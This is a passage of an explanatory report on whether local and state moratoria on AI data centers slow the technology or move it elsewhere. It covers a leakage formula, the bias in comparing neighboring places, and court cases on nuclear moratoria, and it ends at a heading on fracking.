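# Whether local and state moratoria slow a technology or move it elsewhere

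## What a moratorium does, and how to tell slowing from moving

A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on approving or carrying out an activity. A ban is a stop with no end date. In the United States, towns, counties and states have used both against technologies that the rest of the country allows: nuclear reactors, hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas (fracking), genetically modified crops and, most recently, data centers, the large computer buildings that run artificial intelligence (AI). By August 2026 local governments had enacted more than 530 laws that ban or restrict data centers, according to a count by the news outlet Heatmap, cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*.

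It is easier to tell whether a restriction keeps a technology out of one town than whether it leaves the country with less of it, because a developer who cannot build in one county may build in the next, wait, or give up. Displacement is activity that a restriction moves from one place to another. The net reduction is the drop in the restricted place minus displacement, which equals the drop in the total across all places.

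Most moratoria are meant to give governments more time. State law usually requires a local government to find that it needs the pause to study a land use or rewrite its rules, and to set an end date, often no more than a year away, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year pause on data centers with a permanent ban on those above 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*, a guide from a research group that recommends such pauses. Many other governments lift the pause, or let it lapse, once they have permanent standards for noise, setbacks or water use. Those standards may matter more to a developer than the pause did, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's advice to clients.

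### Who can stop what

No single office in the United States approves or refuses a data center. The building stands on a definite plot of land, so state and local authorities usually decide on the site, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains. (The service is the research arm of Congress.)

A town's main tool is zoning, the law that assigns uses to land. The power to suspend zoning approvals comes from the state, and states differ. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have statutes that expressly let local governments declare a moratorium; Minnesota's caps it at one year. Where no statute mentions moratoria, a town may be able to rely on the police power, its general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. New York's attorney general and a Louisiana court have accepted that kind of argument. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected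 it in 2001, reasoning that the power to write a zoning ordinance does not necessarily include the power to suspend one. Columbia Law School lists recent data center pauses ranging from 60 days (Ypsilanti, Michigan) to nearly three years (Harvey County, Kansas).

Counties in many states hold similar powers over land outside city limits, but WilmerHale notes that Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally lack zoning authority.

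States issue many of the environmental permits and have most of the authority over electricity. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, point out that the Federal Power Act leaves the siting of power plants mainly to the states, and that state regulators oversee most of what utilities do. A state can use either power to stop a building that the town has approved. In July 2026, New York's governor paused environmental permits for large data centers for up to a year. In August, the governor of Texas halted data center projects until their requests to connect to the grid were audited. A moratorium can also cover a single utility. One blocked new data center connections to AEP Ohio's grid until July 2025.

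States can also block local limits through preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. West Virginia has used it to stop local ordinances that would limit large data center projects.

Federal agencies are involved only in particular cases, such as when a developer may need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval for a reactor or a land agency's approval for a site on federal land. Congress could go much further, and two bills introduced in 2026 would halt data center construction nationwide until it passes protective laws. The most likely legal basis for such a halt is Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. No court has directly ruled on whether that power covers data centers, according to the legislative news site Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report. Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers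 want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*, also describes the outer limit of federal authority as untested. It is settled, however, that Congress may not order state officials to regulate on its behalf.

A government's refusal applies only within its own territory. If a town rejects a project, the nearest alternative site may be ten minutes away, but if a state does, the project has to go to another state. A national halt would leave only foreign sites.

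### Rules on sites, companies and markets

A site-based restriction governs what people may build or do on land within a jurisdiction. In February 2026, for example, Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year moratorium on data center development that covers all property in the city. It does not restrict what a developer does in the next suburb.

A company-based restriction governs what a firm may do, wherever its facilities are. One example would be a federal law that barred companies from training AI models above a set size without a license, since a company could not avoid it by renting a building in another county. The closest equivalent in current data center policy is the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, in which Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies promised to pay the full cost of the power for their data centers. The pledge applies wherever a company's data centers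 are, though Lawson and colleagues note that it has no enforcement mechanism.

A market-based restriction governs what people may sell or import. If a state bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, farmers in other states must change their henhouses or give up that state's customers.

Each type of rule leaves a different way for the activity to continue. Under a site rule, it can move to another site. A company rule covers the firm everywhere, but a competitor outside the rule may take over the work. Under a market rule, a farmer can still sell the forbidden eggs in states that allow them, so the effect depends on how large the closed market is. Local data center moratoria are site rules, so relocation is the first thing to look for.

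### Moved, delayed, replaced or lost

Suppose a developer plans a data center campus that would draw one gigawatt (GW) of power, about as much as a large AI campus uses. The county declares a moratorium before the developer has its permits.

The campus may move, meaning that the developer builds it somewhere else because of the moratorium. The AI Now Institute cites a data center project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The campus may instead be delayed and open on the original site after the pause ends. It may be lost, meaning that nobody builds it, or anything that serves the same purpose, anywhere. Or there may be substitution, in which a different technology replaces the restricted one. Power plants are a clearer example of this than data centers. If a state forbids a reactor and the utility builds a gas plant, the country has one fewer reactor than it would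 have had, but about as much electricity. Whether the restriction worked then depends on whether one cares about the number of reactors or the amount of electricity.

A project can have more than one of these outcomes. Moving usually delays a project, because the new site needs land, permits and a place in the queue for power. Suppose the 1 GW campus moves to another state and opens nine months late. For those nine months, the country has one gigawatt less than it otherwise would, a loss of 0.75 GW-years (a GW-year is one gigawatt running for one year). A count of finished buildings will not show this loss, because the whole gigawatt eventually comes into service.

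A pause delays a project only if nothing else was already holding it up. According to Lawson and colleagues, grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center. A developer facing a three-year wait for power would not be delayed by a one-year zoning pause, provided work on the grid connection can continue during the pause. The same pause could delay a project by a full year on a site where power is ready.

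### The leakage rate

The leakage rate, L, is the share of the stopped activity that reappears elsewhere. If L is 0, the total falls by the full amount stopped, and if L is 1, all of the activity has moved. For example, if a restriction stops 100 units and L is 0.7, 70 units reappear elsewhere and the net reduction is 30.

Economists usually explain leakage through prices. A restriction makes the product scarcer, which raises its price. The higher price leads producers outside the restriction to make more and some buyers to buy less. L depends on the relative strength of these two responses.

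Elasticity measures such a response as the percentage change in quantity that follows a one percent change in price. If producers have a supply elasticity of 1, they increase output by one percent when the price rises by one percent. If buyers have a demand elasticity of 0.3 (omitting the minus sign), they buy 0.3 percent less after the same price rise.

Suppose the whole market supplies Q units, and the unrestricted places account for a share s of that supply. Let e be the supply elasticity in those places and d the size of the demand elasticity. A restriction removes a small quantity R, and the price rises by a small fraction x.

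- Producers in the unrestricted places add s·Q·e·x units.
- Buyers take d·Q·x fewer units.
- The two responses together must fill the hole, so R = s·Q·e·x + d·Q·x.

Leakage is the producers' part divided by the whole. Q and x cancel, which leaves

L = s·e / (s·e + d).

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive the same relation for oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, using an average supply elasticity over all producers. Producers who cannot respond to the price count as zero in that average, which is where s comes from. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004) give an older version in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, for forest reserves that take timber off the market. They put leakage at 47 percent when both elasticities are 1 and the reserve had supplied a tenth as much timber as the remaining forests.

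Now suppose a state with 5 percent of supply imposes a restriction, so that s = 0.95, and let d = 0.3. Five percent is realistic for data centers, because Lawson and colleagues report that 15 states together used 80 percent of the country's data center electricity, a little over 5 percent each on average. The elasticities are illustrative.

| Supply elasticity elsewhere (e) | Calculation | Leakage rate (L) | Fall in the total per 100 units stopped |
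|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.3) | 0.76 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.3) | about 0.39 | about 61 |

The restriction is the same in both rows, but the total falls two and a half times as much in the second, where producers elsewhere find it hard to expand.

The size of the restricted area matters little until it becomes very large. For a single town, s is practically 1, and with e = 1 the formula gives 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the state. If the restricted places had held half of all supply, the formula would give about 0.63, though it is meant for small changes and is only a rough guide there. Murray and colleagues conclude that small interventions leak proportionally more than large ones, so a project's small size is no reason to ignore leakage.

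In this model, the common claim that everything moves is true (L = 1) only if buyers do not respond to price at all, or if producers elsewhere can supply any amount at the same price. Prest and colleagues find both conditions implausible for oil, and they estimate that taking a barrel off the market avoids roughly 40 to 50 percent of its life-cycle emissions. That result may not apply to other technologies. Oil fields are scarce and differ in cost, but if hundreds of counties can offer similar land and power on similar terms, e could be far above 1, and at e = 10 the formula gives L = 0.97. Leakage estimates for American forest programs alone range from under 10 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the activity and the region, so there is no general rate that can be applied to other cases.

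L also changes over time, because producers can do little in the first months and much more after some years. Daigneault and Sohngen (2008) found that American timber markets took five to eight years to adjust to the large supply shock of the late 1980s. Measurements may therefore show a real cut after one year and mostly displacement after eight, and both could be accurate for the year measured.

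Estimates should therefore count leakage and delay separately. Suppose restrictions stop 10 GW of data centers, L (the share that moves elsewhere) is 0.76, and that capacity opens nine months late. Then 2.4 GW is never built, and delay to the other 7.6 GW loses 5.7 GW-years. Over the first five years after the planned opening, the total loss is 17.7 GW-years out of 50, about a third of it from delay.

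The formula does not distinguish substitution from outright loss, because the part that does not leak, 1 − L, includes both. For oil, Prest and colleagues split the fall in consumption in two, so that drivers who switch to electric cars are counted separately from drivers who stay at home.

### Why the neighbor is a poor yardstick

A simple way to measure a restriction's effect is to compare the restricted place with a similar neighbor, for example New York, which banned fracking, with Pennsylvania, which did not. If activity moves to the neighbor, this comparison overstates the effect, because the neighbor's activity then includes what moved there.

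Suppose two adjoining counties each add 100 units a year. One adopts a restriction, and its additions fall to 60. Of the 40 units it stopped, 30 move next door, where additions rise to 130. The gap between the counties is now 70, but their combined total has fallen by only 10, from 200 to 190. Each moved unit widens the gap by two, because one county loses it and the other gains it. If all 40 units had moved, the gap would have been 80 and the net reduction zero. Comparing the two counties therefore makes the restriction look more effective when more of the stopped units move, even though the total falls by less.

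Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, works out this bias for the standard method, in which a researcher subtracts the change in untreated places from the change in treated ones. This also subtracts any spillover, so a gain next door makes the fall in the restricted place look too large. Synthetic control, which compares the treated place with a weighted blend of untreated ones, has the same weakness. Statisticians call the problem contamination or interference, and *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) mentions California's tobacco control program as a classic case.

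Air pollution law shows how much the distinction between slowing and moving can matter. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 and 1977, polluting factories faced stricter rules in counties whose air failed the federal standards. Like a local moratorium, these rules restricted an industry in some places and not others. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2001) found that between 1972 and 1987 the regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the unregulated ones. Reading that figure as a national loss would count any job that moved from a regulated county to an unregulated one twice, once as a loss and once as a gain elsewhere, even though the country had not lost it.

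In *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same law to separate decline in regulated areas from growth elsewhere. They found that over 20 years, employment in regulated areas fell by 25.2 percent relative to unregulated areas. Because this gap alone can't show how much came from each, they built a model of trade between places and of firms with several plants. In the model, 55 percent of the overall gap comes from decline in the regulated areas and 45 percent from growth in the others, while the total output of polluting industries falls by 1.3 percent. The fall in total output is much smaller than the employment gap partly because the regulated counties held only some of the industry to begin with. The 55–45 split depends on a calibrated model, so it is less certain than the gap itself.

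The same study found that about 40 percent of the leakage came from firms that shifted work among their own plants, a channel the price formula misses. A company with sites in several states can move a project from one to another without waiting for the market price to rise.

Comparing a place with others farther away can help. Butts discusses the federal Empowerment Zones, a program of business incentives for poor neighborhoods. Researchers who compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet found no significant effect. Others compared them with neighborhoods that had applied unsuccessfully, most of them far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. Benefits that spilled just over the boundary would explain the difference. Spillovers of this kind hide a policy's effect when neighbors are the comparison, whereas displacement exaggerates it. But using distant places works only if spillovers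 stay local. Butts states this as an assumption, and it fails when a shock affects the whole national market. Data center developers can choose among many states, so a distant county may be no better a comparison than the one next door.

A sound test needs the total across every place the activity could plausibly go, which for some technologies includes other countries. It also needs dates, to distinguish late projects from those that never came, and a record of what happened to the stopped projects. That record should exclude projects with vested rights, which may go ahead despite the moratorium because they had obtained their permits, or in some places applied for them, before the rule changed. The test must also allow for projects that would have failed anyway, since counting the full capacity of every stopped proposal as lost would overstate the moratorium's effect. Lawson and colleagues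 cite a May 2026 Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50 to 60 percent of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time.

Data centers are easier to follow than oil. Prest and colleagues point out that if a well in New Mexico shuts and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more in response, nobody can observe the connection. A gigawatt campus has an owner and an address, so journalists or researchers can often find out where the owner went next. They will still miss cases in which the first company gives up and a rival, seeing unmet demand, enlarges a campus three states away. Tracing projects by name therefore undercounts displacement, and the missing part can show up only in the total.

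## Three answers, and where they disagree

People who argue over data center restrictions mostly take one of three positions. Some think the restricted activity moves elsewhere. Others think restrictions slow it, so the country gets less of the technology or gets it later. Still others think most restrictions change little anywhere, because they stop almost nothing that developers would have built.

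People who expect relocation think the leakage rate, L, is close to 1. People who expect a slowdown think L is well below 1, or that moving takes years. People who expect little change think R, the amount that restrictions stop, is small to begin with.

Relocation and a small R can produce the same national total. Suppose restrictions cover sites where developers have proposed 10 GW. If developers would have built all of it and 9.5 GW moves elsewhere, the total falls by 0.5 GW. It falls by the same amount if they would have built only 1 GW and half of that moves. But a wider restriction could also block the capacity that moved, which is 9.5 GW in the first case and only 0.5 GW in the second.

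### Restrictions move the activity

The theory behind this view predates the data center boom. In *City Limits* (1981), the political scientist Paul Peterson objected to colleagues who studied cities as if they were small nations. Unlike a nation, a city cannot decide who enters its territory, tax imports or issue its own currency, and so, in his words, "City politics is limited politics." Its tax base depends on investors and workers who can leave for another town if the terms there are better. Peterson therefore expected officials to favor policies that strengthen the local economy and avoid those that drive investment away, whichever local faction is in power. *Are Economic Developers Still Held Hostage to the Mobility of Capital?* traces the idea to the economist Charles Tiebout, who modeled cities as competing by offering different combinations of services and taxes.

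If Peterson's argument holds for moratoria, a developer refused in one town will build in another, and officials who know this will seldom refuse. In 2026, Maine's governor, Janet Mills, acted much as Peterson would have expected when she vetoed an 18-month pause on large data centers. The bill made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill, which she said would bring more than 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* The hundreds of local restrictions adopted elsewhere are hard to reconcile with the prediction that officials seldom refuse. But they are compatible with projects moving, since officials may refuse a data center knowing that a neighboring town will get it.

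Data center projects seem especially easy to relocate. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that they need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, much of which is available in many places. Miklian's study of when local resistance succeeds, *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), likewise describes their locations as more interchangeable than those of most large projects.

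The industry's warnings follow the same reasoning. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Commercial Property Executive that a statewide moratorium would signal that the state is "closed for business" and send its investment, jobs and tax revenue to nearby areas. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, used the same phrase about New York's pause. Its *New York Chooses Stagnation Over Smart Data Center Policy* contrasts the state with Louisiana, where the group says data center projects have directed more than $1.6 billion in contracts to local businesses. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment for data centers, makes the argument most bluntly. Its *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* notes that six large companies are expected to spend $785 billion on capital projects in 2026, and concludes that this money "doesn't disappear, it relocates."

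Opponents of a national moratorium make a similar argument about other countries. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called the idea "a complete capitulation" to China, and that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said it would let China move faster. This is a claim about relative position, since the American lead would shrink even if China built exactly what it would have built anyway and no capacity moved.

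Purser shares many of the concerns about AI that motivate the proposed moratorium, but she expects it to drive developers to friendlier states and countries, often with weaker environmental rules. She also expects the United States to lose the leverage it gets from having the facilities on its own soil. Her example is Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The region kept building, but the example doesn't show how much of that building would have been in Singapore without the pause. Purser also allows that a national moratorium might slow growth somewhat.

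People who support a pause can also accept this argument. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for people who want to restrict data centers, warns that developers facing a local or state limit may go to an adjacent district or state. The institute describes this as a "collective action problem" and calls for a federal moratorium as well as local ones.

Some people who want to pause AI development itself draw the same conclusion. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national bill in March 2026. Sanders's office described its purpose as ensuring "the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would also restrict exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable AI rules, which Purser reads as an attempt to stop capacity from moving abroad. Other supporters of a pause want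 an international treaty, verified by monitoring data centers, because a halt in one country would not bind its rivals.

### Restrictions slow it

The AI Now Institute also states the opposite hope. *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* says the institute's proposals are aimed mainly at "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data center development at the local and state level. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), which criticizes moratoria, summarizes the logic as curbing digital growth by starving it of energy. Since the institute accepts that developers move, a single town's refusal can serve its aim only if good alternative sites are scarce, moving is expensive, or other towns refuse as well.

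Some evidence suggests that good sites are scarce. Land is plentiful, but a large campus needs a lot of power at one point on the grid, and soon. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) quotes Julie Bolthouse, a land use campaigner in northern Virginia, who says that customers in her area have contracted for 47 GW of power on a grid that peaks at 23 GW. The wait for a grid connection has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Fortune (2026) reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley projects a 38 GW shortfall in power for American data centers between 2026 and 2028, and sees the accumulation of local decisions, which federal policy cannot reach, as the constraint on the buildout.

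A local moratorium can rule out a site that is hard to replace. In Apex, North Carolina, a developer proposed a 250-megawatt campus a few miles from a nuclear plant and its large cooling reservoir, close to both power and water. The town council unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium and the developer withdrew, according to Iceotope. The developer can look for land in the next county, but few counties have both a nuclear plant and a large reservoir.

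Research on subsidies also casts doubt on the idea that one place is as good as another. State and local governments have often paid companies to locate in places the companies had already chosen, according to work that Miklian cites. Those companies presumably saw something there that they could not easily get elsewhere. *Semisovereign Cities*, a reply to economic theories of city politics, reviews the research on tax incentives and finds that it does not show that local governments are as tightly constrained as those theories claim.

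Delay can be expensive even when a project eventually goes ahead. Breana Wheeler of BREEAM USA, which sets standards for sustainable buildings, told Commercial Property Executive that for an industry in such a hurry, a pause "might as well be a ban." A developer's losses depend on when a refusal comes. Miklian explains that developers sign land options and infrastructure agreements before construction, and sometimes before the public hears of the project. A refusal after those commitments can waste money and months of preparation, whereas an earlier one leaves the developer free to look elsewhere at little cost.

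Industry lobbying against moratoria is indirect evidence that moving is expensive or slow. If companies could build the same data centers next door at the same price and on the same schedule, they would have little reason to fight a moratorium. The lobbying does not show how much money or time moving would add, and some of it may aim to keep other places from copying the moratorium rather than to save a particular site.

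Scarcity would also affect developers who were never refused. Developers that lose a site bid for the remaining ones, which raises the price of land with power for everyone and may make some projects no longer worth building. In the leakage formula, this corresponds to a low supply elasticity elsewhere, and so to a low L. Customers also cannot easily use existing buildings instead, because vacancy in the main American data center markets was at a record low of 1.4 percent at the end of 2025, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reproduced in Commercial Property Executive.

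Campaigners rely most on the chance that one refusal will encourage others. In Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the North Carolina organizer Rania Masri answers the claim that data centers are inevitable by pointing to the spread of local moratoria, including 20 in her state. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

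Local groups in Seattle began holding forums on data centers in the fall of 2025, before anyone had publicly announced a large project in the city. At first they thought of helping communities in central Washington. In April 2026, news broke that four technology companies wanted permits for at least five large data centers in Seattle. Within months the city had a moratorium, according to Waging Nonviolence (2026). A company that leaves one town because of organized opposition may face the same organizers, or people they have advised, in the next.

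Developers seem to take this possibility seriously. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw proposals before a formal vote to avoid giving opponents a public rejection that other counties can cite.

Campaigners' tallies are weaker evidence. MediaJustice, a group that supports campaigns against data centers, says organizers from South Memphis, Tucson and the Texas Panhandle have stopped or stalled $3.7 billion in projects. That total does not separate canceled projects from those that moved or were delayed, and the AI Now Institute's example of a project that crossed a state line also comes from Memphis.

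In Peterson's account, a company's threat to build elsewhere is powerful because officials want the investment. Miklian argues that the threat doesn't work on residents who want the facility gone. Data centers bring few permanent jobs, and their neighbors have to live with the noise, the water use and the demand for power. In November 2026, voters took the restrictive side in every local ballot question on data centers that Miklian identified.

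A company's threat to leave still works on some people. Miklian distinguishes residents who want to keep a project out from those who want time to study it and those who want better terms. If the company leaves, residents who want better terms can lose the chance to get them, and officials who are counting on the tax revenue can lose that revenue.

Miklian explains why a town might refuse despite the risk of losing the project. This does not show that less gets built overall, since the developer can still build elsewhere. The total falls only if enough other towns refuse for the same reason, because Peterson's mechanism depends on other places being willing to compete for the project.

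### Most restrictions change little

Brookings, a policy research organization in Washington, takes a middle view of moratoria as policy. Its *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) accepts that a pause may give a community time to negotiate benefits or decide whether it wants data centers at all. But it argues that pauses will not slow the national momentum behind projects already under way, and that slower construction would not end the demand for computing. Even Ruddock, who campaigns for moratoria, saw few signs in December 2025 that the flood of investment announcements would slow in 2026.

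SemiAnalysis makes the most detailed case, which starts from the difference between announcing a data center and building one. A developer can announce a campus with a press release and a preliminary estimate of its power supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past the riskiest stage only when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power and approved permits. Most projects reported as canceled had not reached that point. In Texas, the grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large power users in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Developers were never going to build most of that, so refusing a random portion of it would probably not have prevented any construction.

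They add that moratoria tend to be adopted where little was planned. Four Indiana counties that adopted them had no data centers, and SemiAnalysis knew of no projects there past the early stages. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, had less than 5 megawatts planned, by the firm's count. Miklian, using different records, also finds that most counties that adopted restrictions had no recorded project.

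SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells its data to large technology companies, energy and industrial firms, and Wall Street investors, and much of the article promotes its forecasts over free ones. Those customers have reason to want accurate numbers, but outsiders cannot check the full model.

The firm's stable forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about 2029, when projects that restrictions stopped at an early stage would have opened. The firm cites the forecast as a sign that the alarm is overblown, because its estimate of how much capacity the largest cloud companies will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months. By the firm's own account, however, a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so most capacity due in 2026 must have been well advanced before that year's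 wave of restrictions.

Exemptions reduce the effect further. When Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more in March 2026, it let two projects already in permitting continue under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, likewise exempted a project by the AI cloud company Nebius that was already under review. Miklian cites both cases. A council that exempts the projects it knows about restricts only later ones. Some councils may intend this, because the pause gives them time to write rules for future applicants.

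Many pauses also end before they can have much effect. Birmingham's was to last 180 days, a small part of a four-year development. In posts on X collected by PulseAugur, SemiAnalysis observes that governments often reject proposed moratoria and that the ones they adopt eventually expire, unlike laws. The firm thinks it matters more how many projects remain viable under the permanent rules and electricity prices that follow. On that reasoning, a moratorium can lead to permanent rules that stop projects even if it stops none itself.

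The same analysts, Knuhtsen and colleagues, also expect displacement. They think nothing is lost when a speculative project is cancelled, and they write that local opposition rarely ends a serious one. The developer usually goes to a friendlier jurisdiction, files a modified design or chooses land that needs fewer approvals, and large operators hold land in several places partly for this reason. They accept that opposition occasionally delays a well-funded project for a long time, and they expect one large campus in New Mexico to open only in 2029, after trouble over permits, a gas pipeline and local resistance.

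### Does the restriction reach real projects?

The most direct test is to list the projects that a restriction stopped and check whether developers had what they needed to build them. If most of the projects had no land, no power and no customer, or if the ordinance exempted the ones that did, the restriction changed little. If it stopped projects that had a site, a power supply and funding, then R is substantial, and the disagreement is about how much of it moved elsewhere.

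Restrictions in places without projects are harder to judge. A moratorium has no effect if the county would never have attracted a developer, but a developer refused elsewhere might have gone there next. Miklian suggests that communities can rule themselves out before any company names a site. An inventory of stopped projects would miss this effect, because no developer files an application where a moratorium is already in place. To detect it, a researcher would need to know whether developers avoided these counties after the vote and how suitable the counties were, judging by their power lines, land and distance from customers.

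### Is there room elsewhere?

The relocation view is right if developers who are turned away soon open campuses of similar size elsewhere at similar cost. The slowdown view is stronger if they accept smaller sites, wait years for power or give up.

Land prices would help where individual projects are hard to follow. Companies now sell or lease land that has a grid connection or will soon get one, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say some of these companies are doing very well. If restrictions are making usable sites scarce, the price of such land should rise in places that still allow data centers, and rise more after large refusals than small ones. A general rise would not be enough evidence, because demand for AI computing could cause it without any moratorium. If prices in those places hardly respond, either usable sites are plentiful or the restrictions stopped little, and the list of stopped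 projects should show which.

### Does it spread?

A refusal could make the next one less likely if a neighboring county offers a tax break to attract the project, as Peterson's theory would predict. It could also make the next one more likely if the neighbor's residents copy the ordinance and contact the people who won. As restrictions spread among places that developers want, fewer alternatives remain and L falls. If they spread only among places that developers would never have chosen, the number of moratoria rises without affecting construction.

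Developers often look for land in several neighboring counties at once, so restrictions may cluster on a map because those counties are reacting to similar proposals rather than to each other. Better evidence that restrictions spread from one county to another would be a county that acts soon after its neighbor, has no proposal of its own, and uses the same text or works with the same campaigners. Researchers would still have to check whether developers had any interest in that county.

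### Is the restricted step the one that limits the total?

A data center needs an approved site, a power supply, electrical equipment and chips, and the scarcest of these limits how much companies can build. Suppose the country has enough transformers for 8 GW of new data centers in a year, and approved sites for 10 GW. If restrictions remove 1 GW of sites, companies still build 8 GW, but if restrictions remove 3 GW, companies build only 7 GW. Losing the first 2 GW of sites doesn't reduce construction, and each gigawatt lost after that reduces it by 1 GW.

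Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several major manufacturers of electrical equipment are sold out for three to four years on their main lines, and that if one buyer drops out, the next in the queue takes its place. Refusing a campus may therefore displace development even if the refused company never builds again, because its transformers could go to a campus in another state, which would then open earlier.

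Approved sites standing idle while their owners wait for transformers, chips or a grid connection would support the view that restrictions change little. If companies were instead storing chips and transformers because they had nowhere to install them, that would support the view that restrictions slow the technology. Limits on supply and limits on permission can overlap, because a power plant or a pipeline also needs permission. *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025), a guide from the AI Now Institute, includes proposals to block the expansion of fossil fuel supply for data centers and to oppose looser nuclear rules. If such measures succeeded, a developer with an approved site might still have no way to power it.

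The limiting step can also change. Hitachi Energy does not expect its new transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, to operate until 2028. If equipment becomes easier to get after that but sites do not, restrictions that had no effect on the total in 2026 could reduce it a few years later.

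## Whether the restrictions survive in law

A restriction stops nothing if a court or legislature removes it before any developer gives up, so R is zero however strict the ordinance was. Opponents of a local restriction can argue that the state never gave the local government the power to impose it, or that a higher government's law preempts it.

The leading cases can help show which arguments win, but not how often such legal challenges succeed. Most restrictions never reach an appeals court, and those that do tend to involve a company with enough at stake to pay for years of litigation.

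### Nuclear power: cost and safety

In 1976 California stopped certifying new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission found that a federal agency had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempted the moratorium. A district court agreed, but an appeals court did not. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*.

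The Court read the Act as giving the federal government control of radiation safety and leaving states to decide whether they need more power plants, what kind, where and at what cost. Federal control of safety is exclusive, so a state safety rule is invalid even if it contradicts no particular federal rule, a doctrine called field preemption. The Court rejected California's argument that a state may forbid new reactors until the federal government satisfies the state's safety concerns.

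The moratorium survived because California also gave an economic reason for it. If storage pools filled up and the waste had nowhere to go, reactors might have to shut down, which made building them a financial risk for electricity customers. A legislative committee had called the problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related."

The utilities doubted that this was the real reason, arguing that if California cared about cost, it would also have stopped them from building reactors in other states. The Court answered that no utility seemed to be planning to do so, and declined to search for the legislature's true motive. A state restriction can therefore be lawful even if it leaves the activity free to move across the border. The Court concluded that Congress had left states enough authority for nuclear development to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons,"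 and that only Congress could change that.

The moratorium stayed in force, but it is unclear whether the utilities would have built new plants if they had won. The trial court found that they would revive their plans, but the utilities told the Supreme Court that they would not build in California again unless most of the state's certification rules were also removed.

Vermont lost a similar case because of its reasons for legislating. Two statutes had given its legislature a say over spent fuel storage at the Vermont Yankee reactor and over whether the plant could keep running. The plant's owner, Entergy, sued in 2011, soon after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had renewed the plant's license for 20 years. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the Atomic Energy Act preempted both statutes. In a separate opinion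 quoted in The Commons' *State does not have authority to shut down Vermont Yankee*, Judge Susan Carney wrote that no reader of the record could deny that the statutes were "grounded in safety concerns." Later in the month of the ruling, Entergy announced that it would close the plant anyway, for economic reasons.

In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the role of a state's motive in deciding whether federal law overrides its ban. Virginia bans uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine there argued that the ban was really about radiation. Six justices upheld the ban because federal nuclear regulation begins only after the ore is mined. Three of the six, led by Justice Neil Gorsuch, warned courts against searching for hidden motives at all. The other three, led by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought that warning went further than the case required.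 A state's motive may still matter when it restricts something federal law closely regulates, such as building a reactor.

Gorsuch also doubted that bans like Virginia's would do much to hold back nuclear power, since utilities could get uranium from other American and foreign sources. These alternatives helped the state because the company had argued that the ban obstructed Congress's goals, which is harder to show when the supply can come from elsewhere.

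For data centers, this line of cases mostly favors local governments. No federal agency licenses data centers the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so a county that objects to noise, water use or power bills is not regulating a field reserved for the federal government. If a campus had its own reactor, a county that refused the reactor because it feared radiation would have a weak case, though objections about land use or cost would stand a better chance.

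### Fracking: where a town may say no

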